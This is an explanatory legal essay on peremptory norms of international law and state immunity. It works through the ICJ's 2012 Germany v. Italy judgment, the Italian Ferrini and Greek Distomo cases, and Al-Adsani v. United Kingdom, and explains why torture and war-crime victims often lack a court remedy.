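# Peremptory norms without remedies: state immunity, limits on jurisdiction, and the enforcement of absolute limits on AI

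## What peremptory norms are, and what a remedy requires

A peremptory norm (or *jus cogens*, Latin for "compelling law") is a rule of general international law from which no state may depart and which only a later rule of the same rank can change. The prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture are the standard examples. Two states can usually agree to set aside an ordinary rule between themselves, and a state that objects to a new custom early and persistently enough can avoid being bound by it, but neither option exists for a peremptory norm.

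Peremptory status does not by itself give a court jurisdiction. Someone whom a foreign government has tortured may have no court to hear her claim, even though the rule against torture is one of the strongest in international law. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held in *Germany v. Italy* that a state keeps its immunity before foreign courts even when the claim concerns grave violations of the laws of war.

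### The rank and what follows from it

The definition comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and terminates if it conflicts with a peremptory norm that emerges later. In a 1713 treaty, for instance, Spain gave Britain the right to supply Spanish colonies in the Americas with enslaved Africans. If two states signed such a treaty now, it would have no legal force from the start under Article 53. If an old one had still been in force when the prohibition of slavery became a peremptory norm, it would have ended then under Article 64.

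The most detailed official treatment is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with a long commentary. The Commission is a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. It sets two tests for a peremptory norm. The norm must belong to general international law, so a regional or bilateral rule cannot qualify. The international community of states as a whole must also accept that nobody may derogate from the norm, in addition to accepting it as law. This requires "a very large and representative majority" of states, not unanimity. The Commission also describes these norms as protecting fundamental values, but does not make this a third test. The positions of states determine whether a norm qualifies, and their statements, statutes, court decisions and votes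 are evidence of those positions.

An annex gives eight examples. Six are the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination together with apartheid. The other two are the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and the right of self-determination.

The annex is more modest than it looks. Dire Tladi, who led the project as special rapporteur, had proposed the list as a separate conclusion. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, an online history of the work, records that the members moved it to an annex and confined it to norms that the Commission had already called peremptory in earlier texts. They did not apply their own two tests to the eight norms or try to define each norm's scope. Other norms may have the same rank. The conclusions are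 not a treaty, and a draft resolution of the UN General Assembly (2023) merely took note of them and of the range of comments that governments had made. None of this casts doubt on the peremptory rank of the prohibition of torture, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the European Court of Human Rights have both recognised. The disputes are about which other norms belong on the list and what peremptory rank entails.

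Much of the legal effect of a peremptory norm is on other law. If a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded, the whole treaty is void, and the parties cannot keep the clauses that do not conflict. They sometimes can if the norm emerged after the treaty. No contrary custom can come into existence, and existing ordinary custom gives way to a new peremptory norm. Peremptory norms also override conflicting unilateral promises by states and binding decisions of international organisations. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a dispute over Article 53 or 64 may take it to the ICJ, although a number of states have entered reservations against that procedure. But such disputes are about whether a treaty is valid, and state torture of prisoners seldom involves a treaty.

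A state that breaks an ordinary obligation can sometimes excuse itself, for example by pleading necessity. The International Law Commission allows no such excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, and a state cannot justify genocide as a response to another genocide. In *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe* (2015), an investment tribunal relied on the same principle when it rejected necessity as an excuse for breaches of the prohibition of discrimination.

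Peremptory norms also create obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole and which every state has a legal interest in seeing observed. (Some obligations of this kind, such as those protecting the environment of the high seas, arise from rules that are not peremptory.) Any state may therefore hold the wrongdoer responsible, even if it has suffered no injury. An injured state can claim every form of reparation for itself, but an uninjured state can demand only that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer give assurances against repetition and make reparation for the benefit of the injured state or the victims.

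Finally, a serious breach, meaning a gross or systematic one, places duties on all other states. They must cooperate to end it by lawful means, must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful, and must not help to maintain it. The duty not to recognise is better established than the duty to cooperate. In *Kuwait Airways v. Iraqi Airways* (2002), for example, Britain's House of Lords refused to treat acts that had followed from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as legally valid. In 2001 the Commission was unsure whether customary law already included the duty to cooperate, but by 2022 it considered the duty established. Because the means must be lawful, even a grave breach does not permit other states to break other rules in response.

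All these consequences apply to governments or legal instruments. None of the 23 conclusions gives a torture victim a right to bring a case, and the Commission expressly did not address how particular peremptory norms might affect immunity or the jurisdiction of national courts.

### Who is immune, and from what

State immunity is the right of a state not to stand trial in the courts of another state. It traditionally rests on sovereign equality, the principle that states are equals in law and so none has the authority to judge another. The US Supreme Court gave an early and much-cited version of this argument in *The Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812). Two Americans had recognised a French warship in Philadelphia as their own merchant ship, which French forces had seized at sea and converted. The Court declined to decide who owned it because it was now a warship of a foreign sovereign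 at peace with the United States.

For much of the nineteenth century, courts commonly treated this immunity as absolute, whatever the foreign state had done. That became hard to defend once governments ran railways and shipping lines and bought goods on world markets, because a supplier could not sue a foreign ministry that had not paid. Belgian and Italian courts began to distinguish sovereign acts from commercial ones before 1900. The US State Department adopted the distinction in 1952, and the United States and the United Kingdom put it into statutes in 1976 and 1978. Under this doctrine of restrictive immunity, a foreign state is immune for acts done in the exercise of public power (*acta jure imperii*) but not for commercial or private acts.

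Courts distinguish sovereign acts from commercial ones mainly by the nature of the act. A defence ministry that orders boots is acting commercially, because any buyer can do the same, even though soldiers will wear them. Arrest and detention are sovereign acts. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), an American whom a Riyadh hospital had recruited in the United States alleged that Saudi police had jailed and tortured him after he reported safety defects at work. The Supreme Court held that Saudi Arabia was immune because his claim rested on the use of police power, which is sovereign, and not on the commercial act of hiring him. The move to restrictive immunity let unpaid suppliers sue foreign states but did very little for people in Nelson's position.

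Many statutes also contain a territorial tort exception, which allows a claimant to sue a foreign state for injury or damage caused in the country of the court. The standard example is a car crash involving an embassy driver. The exception does not cover torture in a foreign prison.

Immunity from execution protects a state's property from seizure to satisfy a judgment. It is separate from immunity from trial, so a state that has lost its immunity from trial, or given it up by contract, may still be immune from execution. Seizure is more intrusive than a lawsuit, and states have resisted it more strongly.

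Officials have immunities of their own. Personal immunity protects a few serving office-holders, such as heads of state, for everything they have done, but it ends when they leave office. Functional immunity protects any official, down to a prison guard, and continues after they leave office, but it covers only acts done in an official capacity. A serving president accused of ordering torture can rely on personal immunity, and a retired police chief accused of carrying it out can try to rely on functional immunity. These rules matter most in criminal trials, where the accused is a person and not a state. The International Law Commission deals with them as a separate topic, on which it adopted 18 draft articles at first reading, according to its *Seventy-third Session (2022)*.

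States have tried to put the rules on their own immunity into a single treaty, the Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property. The United Nations (2004) described immunity in the preamble as a generally accepted principle of customary law, and the text has separate parts on immunity from suit and on measures against property. The UN General Assembly (2004) adopted the treaty on the understanding that it does not cover criminal proceedings. It needs thirty parties to enter into force and had thirteen in February 2012, when the ICJ decided *Germany v. Italy*. Twelve more have joined since then, according to the United Nations' depositary register, most recently Libya in 2024 and the Netherlands in April 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* still listed 25 parties in August 2026. China,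 India, Russia and the United Kingdom signed between 2005 and 2007 but have not ratified, and Germany and the United States have neither signed nor ratified.

The 2004 Convention needs five more ratifications to enter into force, so it does not yet bind any state as a treaty. Courts cite it as evidence of customary law, which is reasonable where states agree on a provision and more doubtful where they do not. The parties' declarations show some points of disagreement. Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden understand the Convention as not applying to military activities. Switzerland and Liechtenstein hold that Article 12, the territorial tort exception, does not govern compensation for serious human rights violations committed outside the country where the court sits, and that the law on this point may still develop. The Netherlands adds that states remain free to restrict immunity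 for war crimes or crimes of aggression, in accordance with international law. Entry into force would leave these questions largely unresolved.

### One claim, four conditions

A victim who wants a remedy through the courts needs four things in the same case: a court with jurisdiction, a defendant without immunity, a claimant with a right to sue, and assets that can be seized. Ana, an invented claimant, is a journalist who lives in Country A. On a reporting trip to Country B, the security police arrest her, torture her for three weeks and put her on a plane home. The law prohibits what they did, and she has medical reports and the names of two officers as evidence.

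**A court with jurisdiction.** Country B's courts have jurisdiction over events on its soil, and state immunity doesn't block her claim there because it protects a state only from foreign courts. But the judges may take instructions from the government that tortured her, an amnesty law may bar the claim, and going back could be dangerous. Country A's courts can hear her claim only if a law lets them hear claims about injuries abroad, and living there may not be a sufficient link. The ICJ hears only disputes between states. It also depends on consent to jurisdiction, the rule that an international court can judge a state only if that state has agreed to it. A regional human rights court could take her complaint only if Country B had joined the relevant treaty, which it has not.

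**A defendant without immunity.** Suppose the courts of Country A do have jurisdiction, but Country B pleads state immunity. Under the reasoning in *Nelson*, detention by the security police is a sovereign act, so the commercial exception does not apply. The territorial tort exception does not apply either, because the injury happened in Country B. Ana could instead sue the two officers, who would plead functional immunity, or the president who gave the order, who has personal immunity while in office. Courts normally decide immunity at the outset, so if Country B wins on this point, no judge in Country A will examine the medical reports.

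**A claimant with a right to sue.** Even a court with power over the defendant needs a claimant who is entitled to sue. Only states can bring cases at the ICJ, so Ana cannot sue there herself. Her own government could bring the case, but it may care more about a gas contract. Any other state could in principle invoke Country B's responsibility, since the prohibition of torture is owed to all, but few governments will spend money and risk goodwill to help a stranger. In a national court Ana can sue in her own name if national law gives a private person a claim for damages over a breach of this kind, and some courts will find that it does not. The claim may also have expired, or Country A may have settled its citizens' claims against Country B in a treaty.

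**Assets that can be seized.** Suppose the parliament of Country A removes immunity for torture and gives victims a right to damages. Country B ignores the trial, and Ana wins two million euros. She now has to find property she can seize. She cannot take Country B's embassy, the embassy's working bank account or a visiting warship, and central bank reserves usually have special protection. She is left with property in commercial use, which the 2004 Convention would require to be in the country of the court and connected with the entity she sued. An airline that Country B owns through a separate company will therefore argue that it is not the defendant. Country B can also move its money during the trial, which is presumably why the Netherlands and Norway have insisted, in declarations on the United Nations register, that courts may freeze commercial property before judgment as well as after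 it.

An obstacle at any one of these points is enough to stop Ana, and removing one can bring her to the next. So even after a court or parliament abolishes a particular immunity, victims may still receive no money.

### Three things that "enforcement" can mean

Enforcing international law can mean preventing a breach, declaring that one has occurred or repairing the harm, so people who complain that the law lacks enforcement can mean different things. A breach is prevented if inspectors visit Country B's prisons, or the threat of sanctions makes its government call off the police, before they touch Ana. It is declared when a body with authority finds that Country B tortured her and broke the law. The harm is repaired through compensation, medical care, an apology or whatever else can undo part of it.

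In practice, a breach can be declared illegal long before it ends. In 1971 the ICJ advised that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and that other states had to treat it so. It also observed, as the International Law Commission recalls, that calling a situation illegal does not by itself end it. The declaration was clear and useful, but the breach did not end until Namibia became independent in 1990, nearly nineteen years later. Victims can also receive repair without any declaration, as when a government pays them in a settlement and admits nothing.

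The four conditions describe repair through a court. A declaration alone needs less, since nobody has to find assets to pay compensation. Prevention may need no claimant or trial, only someone with access and the power to interfere in time. Ana might reasonably value a public finding even without compensation. Her position is worst if Country A's courts dismiss her claim because Country B is immune, Country B's own courts refuse to hear it, and no international body has jurisdiction over it. The prohibition of torture still binds Country B in that case, but there is an enforcement gap, meaning that no available procedure can establish the breach or attach a consequence to it.

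## The 2012 judgment in Germany v. Italy

Lawyers usually refer to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) as *Germany v. Italy*. Germany, which brought the case, admitted that its forces had massacred Italians and used them as forced labour during the Second World War, but complained that Italian judges had broken international law by letting the victims sue it.

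### The victims and the earlier settlements

Italy entered the war in June 1940 as Germany's ally, surrendered to the Allies in September 1943 and declared war on Germany the following month. German forces then occupied much of the country. Some of the later claims came from relatives of civilians massacred by those forces. On 29 June 1944, a few days after resistance fighters had killed four German soldiers, members of the "Hermann Göring" division killed 203 civilian hostages in Civitella, Cornia and San Pancrazio.

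Other claims came from civilians whom the Germans had deported to what the ICJ described as "in substance slave labour". German troops seized one of them, Luigi Ferrini, in the province of Arezzo in August 1944, and he had to work in a munitions factory in Germany until the spring of 1945. The remaining claimants had been soldiers. Germany captured several hundred thousand members of the Italian armed forces, refused to treat most of them as prisoners of war, and deported them for forced labour.

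In the Peace Treaty of 1947, Italy waived most of its own and its nationals' wartime claims against Germany. Under two agreements of 1961, Germany paid 40 million Deutsche marks to settle economic questions and another 40 million for Italians whom the Nazis had persecuted because of their race, faith or ideology. In return, Italy declared the outstanding wartime claims settled and promised to cover Germany's losses if Italians sued. Italians could also apply for compensation under a German law of 1953, but most foreigners did not meet its conditions on residence or, later, refugee status.

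In 2000 Germany set up a foundation to pay former forced labourers. Its statute excluded most prisoners of war, on the ground that international law allows a state to put them to work. Thousands of the interned Italian soldiers applied, since Germany had never treated them as prisoners of war. The German authorities replied in 2001 that the Nazi government had lacked the power to take that status away, so the men had legally remained prisoners of war and were not eligible for payment. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the exclusion in 2004, and the European Court of Human Rights declared the soldiers' complaint inadmissible in 2007.

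### *Ferrini* and *Distomo*

Ferrini sued Germany in Arezzo in 1998. Two Italian courts dismissed the claim because Germany was immune, but in March 2004 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary cases, reversed them. The judges agreed that customary law gives states immunity and that Germany's wartime conduct was an exercise of sovereign power. But they reasoned that when two binding rules conflict, a court must apply the higher-ranking one. Deportation for forced labour was a war crime under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, and in their view the rules against such crimes allow no derogation and prevail over all other rules, including those on immunity. The full text of the ruling is in the annexes to Germany's written case in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2009), before the International Court of Justice.

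The Italian judges added two supporting arguments. Foreign courts had recently upheld immunity in torture cases, but the torture in those cases had happened abroad, whereas the crime against Ferrini had begun in Italy. The judges also saw no good reason to let a state plead immunity for an international crime if its officials could no longer plead functional immunity for one.

After Germany lost its immunity, the case returned to Arezzo, where the court held in 2007 that Ferrini had sued too late. In February 2011, more than twelve years after he had filed his claim, the Court of Appeal of Florence reversed that decision and ordered Germany to pay damages.

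By then other victims had also sued, including twelve people in Turin about a month after the 2004 ruling. In 2006 a military court convicted Max Josef Milde, a member of the Hermann Göring division, in his absence for taking part in the Civitella massacres. It ordered him and Germany jointly to compensate the victims' successors, and the Court of Cassation upheld the order against Germany in 2008.

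Greek courts had reached a similar result earlier and then abandoned it. German soldiers massacred civilians in the village of Distomo on 10 June 1944. Relatives sued in 1995, in *Prefecture of Voiotia v. Federal Republic of Germany*, and a court in Livadia entered a default judgment against Germany in 1997. Gavouneli and Bantekas, in *Sovereign immunity-tort exception-jus cogens violations-World War II reparations-international humanitarian law*, put the award at nearly 9.5 billion drachmas, or about $30 million. Greece's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in May 2000. The judges found a customary rule that removed immunity where an occupying force had abused its power against a specific number of civilians, according to the Greek government's summary in *Prefecture of Boeteia v. The Fed. Rep. of Germany, judgment 11/2000* (2000), from CAHDI, a committee of government legal advisers at the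 Council of Europe.

The Greek judges also held that a state implicitly waives its immunity when it violates peremptory norms. The Italian judges in *Ferrini* wanted the same outcome but rejected this argument. They observed that a state that commits serious crimes is unlikely to intend to give up the protection that makes its guilt difficult to establish.

In September 2002 Greece's Special Supreme Court, which settles disputes about the content of generally recognised international law, took the opposite view. The *Margellos* case concerned German acts in the village of Lidoriki in 1944. According to the summary in CAHDI's *X. v. Federal Republic of Germany, judgment 6/2002* (2002), a state remains immune from civil claims over any tort on foreign soil that involved its military forces, in peace or in war. The *Distomo* judgment stayed final, but Greek courts must follow *Margellos* in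 later cases unless they find that customary law has changed. The *Ferrini* judges discussed *Distomo* at length in 2004 but apparently did not know about *Margellos*, as the editors of the English translation pointed out in a footnote.

The Distomo families still could not collect, because Greek law requires the justice minister's permission to enforce a judgment against a foreign state, and the minister did not give it. In *Kalogeropoulou and Others v. Greece and Germany* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights declared a complaint by 257 relatives inadmissible. In 2003, Germany's Federal Supreme Court refused to recognise the award. The families then turned to Italy, where the Court of Appeal of Florence declared the Greek judgments enforceable.

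Germany took Italy to the ICJ in December 2008, but the two governments were on good terms. In a joint declaration five weeks earlier, Germany had acknowledged the "untold suffering" of the Italian victims. Italy had said it respected Germany's decision to go to the Court and expected a ruling to clarify a complex issue.

### What the Court could decide, and by which law

Germany brought the case under a 1957 European treaty in which both states had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. The treaty does not cover disputes about facts from before it took effect between them, in April 1961. Germany's complaint qualified because it concerned Italian court decisions made between 2004 and 2011. Italy's counter-claim that Germany still owed the victims reparation arose from events of 1943 to 1945, so the Court dismissed it in 2010 for lack of jurisdiction. The Court could therefore rule on how Italy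 had treated Germany, but not on whether Germany had done enough for the victims. It could consider unpaid reparation only as a possible reason for Germany to lose its immunity.

No treaty on state immunity bound both countries, so the Court had to apply customary international law. A customary rule needs a settled practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires the practice. The Court looked for both in national judgments and statutes, in the immunity states had claimed when sued in foreign courts, and in what they had said while negotiating the 2004 Convention on immunity. This method put Italy at a disadvantage because both sides agreed that states are generally immune for sovereign acts. Italy therefore had to show that states had already accepted an exception, not just that they should.

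The parties disagreed about which period's law applied. Germany argued for the law of 1943 to 1945, when immunity was broader, and Italy for the law at the time of the Italian proceedings. In paragraph 58 the Court agreed with Italy, because an act's lawfulness depends on the law in force when it occurs, and the act in dispute was the Italian courts' exercise of jurisdiction. The Court added that immunity is essentially procedural, in that it regulates whether a court may hear a case and has no bearing on whether the underlying conduct was lawful. If the Court had applied the earlier law, no recent development could have helped Italy. But the Court later used this procedural view of immunity to reject Italy's argument about peremptory norms.

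The Court also held that murder and deportation by armed forces are sovereign acts even when they are crimes, because a judge has to classify an act before considering whether it was lawful. Italy had conceded that the acts were sovereign in answer to a question from the bench.

### Injury on the territory of the court

Italy first argued that customary international law now includes a territorial tort exception covering sovereign as well as commercial acts. This argument could help only claimants injured in Italy, not soldiers whom the Germans had captured in other countries. Italy cited as evidence the 1972 European Convention on State Immunity, the 2004 Convention, and nine of the ten national immunity statutes that the two sides had identified. All of them contain a territorial tort exception, and none expressly limits it to commercial acts.

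The Court accepted that the exception had begun with traffic accidents and other insurable risks and since grown beyond them. It declined to decide whether custom now removes immunity for sovereign torts in general. It considered only injuries that a foreign state's armed forces, and other state bodies working with them, cause in the forum country during an armed conflict.

The treaties did not support Italy on that question. Article 31 of the European Convention does not affect the immunity of armed forces. The 2004 Convention has no such clause, but the International Law Commission's commentary excludes armed conflict from the tort article, and the chairman of the committee that finished the text told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that the Convention did not cover military activities. No state objected. Two of the nine statutes, those of the United Kingdom and Singapore, exclude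 foreign armed forces altogether. Courts in the other seven countries had never had to apply their statutes to a foreign army in an armed conflict.

The Court gave most weight to national judgments about wartime acts, and every one it found concerned Germany in the Second World War. The table lists the main ones from outside Germany.

| Court | Year | Subject of the claim | Was Germany immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
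| Belgium, first-instance court in Ghent | 2000 | Acts of war in Belgium | Yes |
| Greece, Supreme Court (*Distomo*) | 2000 | Village massacre | No |
| Slovenia, Constitutional Court | 2001 | Deportation to Germany | Yes |
| Serbia, first-instance court in Leskovac | 2001 | Acts of war in Serbia | Yes |
| Greece, Special Supreme Court (*Margellos*) | 2002 | Acts in the village of Lidoriki | Yes |
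| France, Court of Cassation | 2003, 2004, 2006 | Deportation from occupied France | Yes |
| Italy, Court of Cassation (*Ferrini*) | 2004 | Deportation and forced labour | No |
| Brazil, federal court in Rio de Janeiro | 2008 | Sinking of a fishing boat by a submarine | Yes |
| Poland, Supreme Court (*Natoniewski*) | 2010 | Injuries when German forces burned a village | Yes |

The Court treated Greek practice as supporting Germany, because *Margellos* had displaced *Distomo* and the Greek government had blocked enforcement and defended that decision in Strasbourg. This left Italy alone in denying immunity. In paragraph 78 the Court concluded that customary international law still required immunity for what armed forces do on foreign territory during a conflict.

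The sample is thin in that it covers one defendant and one war, and three of the judgments come from lower courts. But the decisions from France, Slovenia and Poland came from the highest courts of countries that Germany had occupied, whose judges had no obvious reason to favour it. The Court also found no statement by any state, in the work on the 2004 Convention or elsewhere, that custom did not require immunity in such cases. On this record it is hard to see how the Court could have found an established exception.

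### The gravity of the crimes

Italy's second argument applied to all the claimants, wherever their injuries had occurred. It had three parts: the crimes were exceptionally grave, the rules against them were peremptory, and the victims had no other way to obtain redress.

In paragraph 82, the Court saw a logical problem in letting immunity depend on the gravity of the act. A judge must rule on immunity before hearing any evidence. If only states that had actually committed grave crimes lost their immunity, the judge would have to hold the trial to find out whether it could take place. If an accusation were enough, anyone could defeat immunity by "skilful construction of the claim".

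This objection is weaker here than in general, because Germany had admitted the crimes throughout and no Italian judge needed a trial to establish them. Courts also rely on a claimant's allegations to decide preliminary questions in other immunity cases, such as whether a dispute is commercial. A gravity exception would differ because an allegation of torture, unlike a description of a contract, already accuses the state of the wrong that the trial is meant to decide. The Court also considered whether states had adopted such an exception despite this objection.

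The ICJ found almost no sign that states had accepted an exception to immunity for grave violations of international law. Courts in Canada, France, New Zealand, Poland, Slovenia and the United Kingdom had all rejected one in cases about torture, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In *Ferrini*, Italy's highest court had relied on the *Pinochet* case, in which Britain's House of Lords allowed criminal proceedings over torture against Chile's former head of state. The ICJ thought *Pinochet* irrelevant because it concerned the criminal prosecution of an individual and turned on the wording of the UN Convention against Torture.

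The US Congress had removed immunity for torture and certain other acts in 1996, but only for countries that the government designates as sponsors of terrorism. No other country had a similar law. In 1999, UN working groups discussed whether the future Convention on immunity should deal with violations of peremptory norms. One of them decided that the issue was not "ripe enough" for codification, and no state proposed an exception in the later debates. The European Court of Human Rights had upheld immunity against a torture claim in *Al-Adsani v. United Kingdom* (2001), by nine votes to eight.

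When a judge asked about this part of its case, Italy answered that the law was changing but that it was "not clear at this stage" whether a general exception for international crimes would emerge. That answer made it hard to argue that custom had already changed by 2004, when the Court of Cassation decided *Ferrini*.

### Peremptory norms and immunity

The next part of the argument, on which *Ferrini* had rested, was that immunity has to give way if granting it conflicts with the peremptory prohibition of deportation to slave labour.

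In paragraphs 92 to 97 the Court found no conflict between state immunity and the prohibitions on killing and deporting people, which it assumed for the sake of argument were peremptory. The law of immunity determines only which courts may hear a case about such acts. A government can obey both sets of rules, because an Italian judge who dismisses a claim against Germany does not deport anyone or declare deportation lawful. The Court added that granting immunity therefore does not recognise a situation created by a serious breach or help to maintain it, both of which international law forbids. Judge Cançado Trindade and many scholars dispute this separation of procedure from substance.

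A second version of the argument is that immunity conflicts with the duty to repair the harm, even if it doesn't conflict with the ban on deportation. The Court replied that the duty to make reparation is separate from the means of carrying it out, and that immunity concerns only the means. It also doubted that full compensation for every individual victim is a peremptory requirement. For a century, almost every peace treaty had either waived reparations or replaced individual claims with lump sums and set-offs between governments. States could not validly have done this if they regarded individual payment as a rule without exceptions.

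A third version holds that, even without a direct conflict, no ordinary rule may stand in the way of enforcing a peremptory one. The Court found no basis for this in the concept of a peremptory norm, and it cited two of its own decisions. In *Arrest Warrant* (2002) it had upheld the immunity of a serving Congolese foreign minister accused of grave international crimes. In *Armed Activities* (2006) it had held that the peremptory rank of a rule did not give the Court jurisdiction over Rwanda. In both cases the Court had accepted that a way of enforcing a peremptory norm was unavailable.

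The Court then returned to national practice and, apart from the Italian judgments, found no decision that accepted the argument from peremptory rank. France's Court of Cassation had come closest in a 2011 case against Libya, when it said that even if a peremptory norm could restrict immunity, the facts before it would not justify doing so.

### Immunity as a last resort, and the refusal to balance

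Finally, Italy argued that its courts had acted because every other attempt to obtain compensation had failed. Germany answered that it had made large sacrifices after the war under settlements in which no Allied country recovered its full losses. It added that it had paid Italy under the 1961 agreements and had paid some Italian forced labourers through the foundation set up in 2000.

The Court acknowledged that Germany had taken significant steps to compensate Italian victims. But it called the exclusion of the interned soldiers a matter of "surprise — and regret", because Germany had denied them compensation on account of a status that it had refused to recognise when that status would have protected them. This criticism had no legal consequence, because the Court found nothing in statutes, judgments or treaties to make immunity depend on whether victims have another effective remedy (paragraph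 101).

The Court also thought that a last-resort test would be very hard to apply. A state would presumably keep its immunity while negotiations had a chance of success and lose it once they had failed, and a judge in one of the two countries would have to decide when that had happened. Where a government had accepted a lump sum for all its citizens' claims and spent it on rebuilding the country, the Court saw no obvious reason why a citizen who received none of it should be able to claim again from the state that paid. This is a strong argument against people whose claims a settlement covered, but it is weaker against the interned soldiers if, as Italy maintained, the earlier settlements had not dealt with their claims.

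Italy's lawyers argued at the hearing that the three parts of its argument should count together even if none was sufficient alone. The Court found no practice to support this either. In paragraph 106 it rejected the idea that a national judge could weigh the victims' interests against the foreign state's, because immunity is a right that the foreign state either has or lacks at the outset. To apply a balancing test, the judge would first have to examine the circumstances of the case, which immunity is supposed to prevent.

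The Court acknowledged in paragraph 104 that Germany's immunity might prevent the victims from obtaining redress in court. It suggested, but did not order, that Germany and Italy negotiate further over the interned soldiers and other unsettled claims.

### The votes and the order

By twelve votes to three, the Court found that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing the victims' claims. Judges Cançado Trindade and Yusuf dissented, as did Giorgio Gaja, whom Italy had appointed as an ad hoc judge because no Italian sat on the Court.

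The other findings against Italy passed by fourteen to one, with only Cançado Trindade opposed. One concerned a legal charge that the Distomo claimants had registered on Villa Vigoni, a German cultural centre near Lake Como. Another concerned the Italian decisions that had declared the Greek judgments enforceable. The ICJ held that an Italian court would have had to grant Germany immunity if the Distomo claimants had brought the same case to it directly, so declaring the Greek judgments enforceable violated Germany's immunity. Both parties had assumed that the issue depended on whether the Greek courts had themselves respected that immunity, but the ICJ could not rule on this because Greece had joined the proceedings only as an intervener and not as a party.

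The Court ordered Italy to ensure that the offending decisions ceased to have effect, including those that were final under Italian law. Italy could do this by legislation or by any other method that achieved the same result. But the Court refused Germany's request for an order to keep such claims out of Italian courts in future, because a court must normally presume that a state will not repeat conduct that has been declared unlawful.

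At first the presumption seemed correct. In January 2014 the Court of Cassation departed from its earlier case law in *Federal Republic of Germany v. Ferrini (Rosanna) and Ferrini (Giuseppe)* (2024), a dispute with Luigi Ferrini's heirs. But later that year Italy's Constitutional Court refused to give full effect to the ruling of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In April 2022 Germany brought a second case against Italy at the ICJ, *Certain Questions of Jurisdictional Immunity and Enforcement of Judgments* (2022).

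### What the Court left open

The judgment is narrower than its reputation suggests, because paragraph 65 confines the tort ruling to armed conflict. The Court did not decide whether a state is immune when its agents kill someone abroad in peacetime. In *Letelier v. Republic of Chile* (1980), an American court denied Chile immunity over an assassination in the United States. The ICJ mentioned that case without criticising it, and nothing in the tort ruling would require a different result today.

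Paragraph 91 also limits the ruling to the immunity of the state itself. The Court did not address whether, or how far, an official can rely on immunity in a criminal trial, so the judgment does not prevent a prosecutor from charging the person who gave the order.

In paragraph 108 the Court also said it did not need to decide whether international law gives an individual victim of a war crime a directly enforceable right to compensation, or whether the 1947 treaty and the 1961 agreements had waived the Italian claims. It called these questions important, and either could have defeated Ferrini even if Germany had not been immune. The Court stated that its ruling on immunity did not affect any responsibility Germany might still have.

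## Whether immunity conflicts with a peremptory norm

Lawyers call the reasoning that the Italian judges used in *Ferrini*, and that the ICJ rejected in 2012, the hierarchy argument. For a torture claim it has four premises:

1. The prohibition of torture is a peremptory norm.
2. State immunity is an ordinary rule of customary law.
3. The two rules conflict when a foreign state pleads immunity from a torture claim.
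4. When a peremptory norm conflicts with an ordinary rule, the peremptory norm prevails.

If all four are true, the court must reject the plea of immunity. The argument would therefore require courts everywhere to deny immunity in torture cases, not just permit Italy to hear such claims, and a court that granted immunity would break international law.

Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2. States give up their immunity by contract and narrow each other's immunity by statute, which they could not do if it were peremptory. Premise 4 has had some opponents. In *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms*, Tladi names seven members of the Commission who objected, wholly or partly, to a draft that described peremptory norms as superior to other rules and as protecting fundamental values, and 23 who supported it. Some objectors thought that state practice did not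 support the description, and some feared that it would add new tests for identifying a peremptory norm. The drafting committee reconsidered the provision in 2022 and kept it, according to its chair's statement to the International Law Commission (2022). As the International Law Commission observes in its commentary, the ICJ did not reject premise 4 in *Germany v. Italy*. The ICJ declined to find that the rules conflicted, so the dispute is about premise 3.

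### *Al-Adsani*

The hierarchy argument failed by one vote at the European Court of Human Rights in 2001. Sulaiman Al-Adsani, a pilot with British and Kuwaiti nationality, went to Kuwait in 1991 to help defend it against Iraq. He came into possession of sex tapes of a sheikh related to the Emir, who blamed him when they began to circulate. According to Al-Adsani, the sheikh took him at gunpoint to a state security prison, where guards beat him for several days. He said that soon after his release the sheikh seized him again, held his head under water in a swimming pool containing corpses, and set fire to petrol-soaked mattresses in a small room with him inside. He returned to England with burns over a quarter of his body.

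Al-Adsani obtained a default judgment against the sheikh, but the English courts held that Kuwait itself was immune. Britain's State Immunity Act allows claims for personal injury only if the foreign state caused the injury in the United Kingdom. He then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Britain had denied him access to a court, a right protected by Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

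The majority of the Grand Chamber accepted that the prohibition of torture is peremptory. But a state may limit the right of access to a court for a legitimate aim if the limit is proportionate, and the majority thought that complying with the international law of immunity met that test. They found no firm basis in treaties or judgments for concluding that states had lost their immunity from civil claims over torture committed abroad. The vote was nine to eight, and Agence Europe (2001), a Brussels news agency, reported the outcome as a narrowly missed chance to protect people better against torture.

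In *Case of Al-Adsani v. the United Kingdom*, Rozakis, Caflisch and colleagues (2001) wrote for six of the eight dissenters. They reasoned that by accepting that the prohibition of torture was peremptory, the majority had also accepted that it overrides any lower-ranking rule, including immunity. They concluded that Kuwait "cannot validly hide behind the rules on State immunity", as quoted by the charity REDRESS in *Al-Adsani v. the United Kingdom*. They also rejected the majority's distinction between criminal and civil cases, reasoning that the effect of a peremptory norm depends on its rank and not on the type of proceedings. Judge Loucaides agreed with them in a separate dissent. Judge Ferrari Bravo complained that the European Court of Human Rights had missed "a very good opportunity to deliver a courageous judgment".

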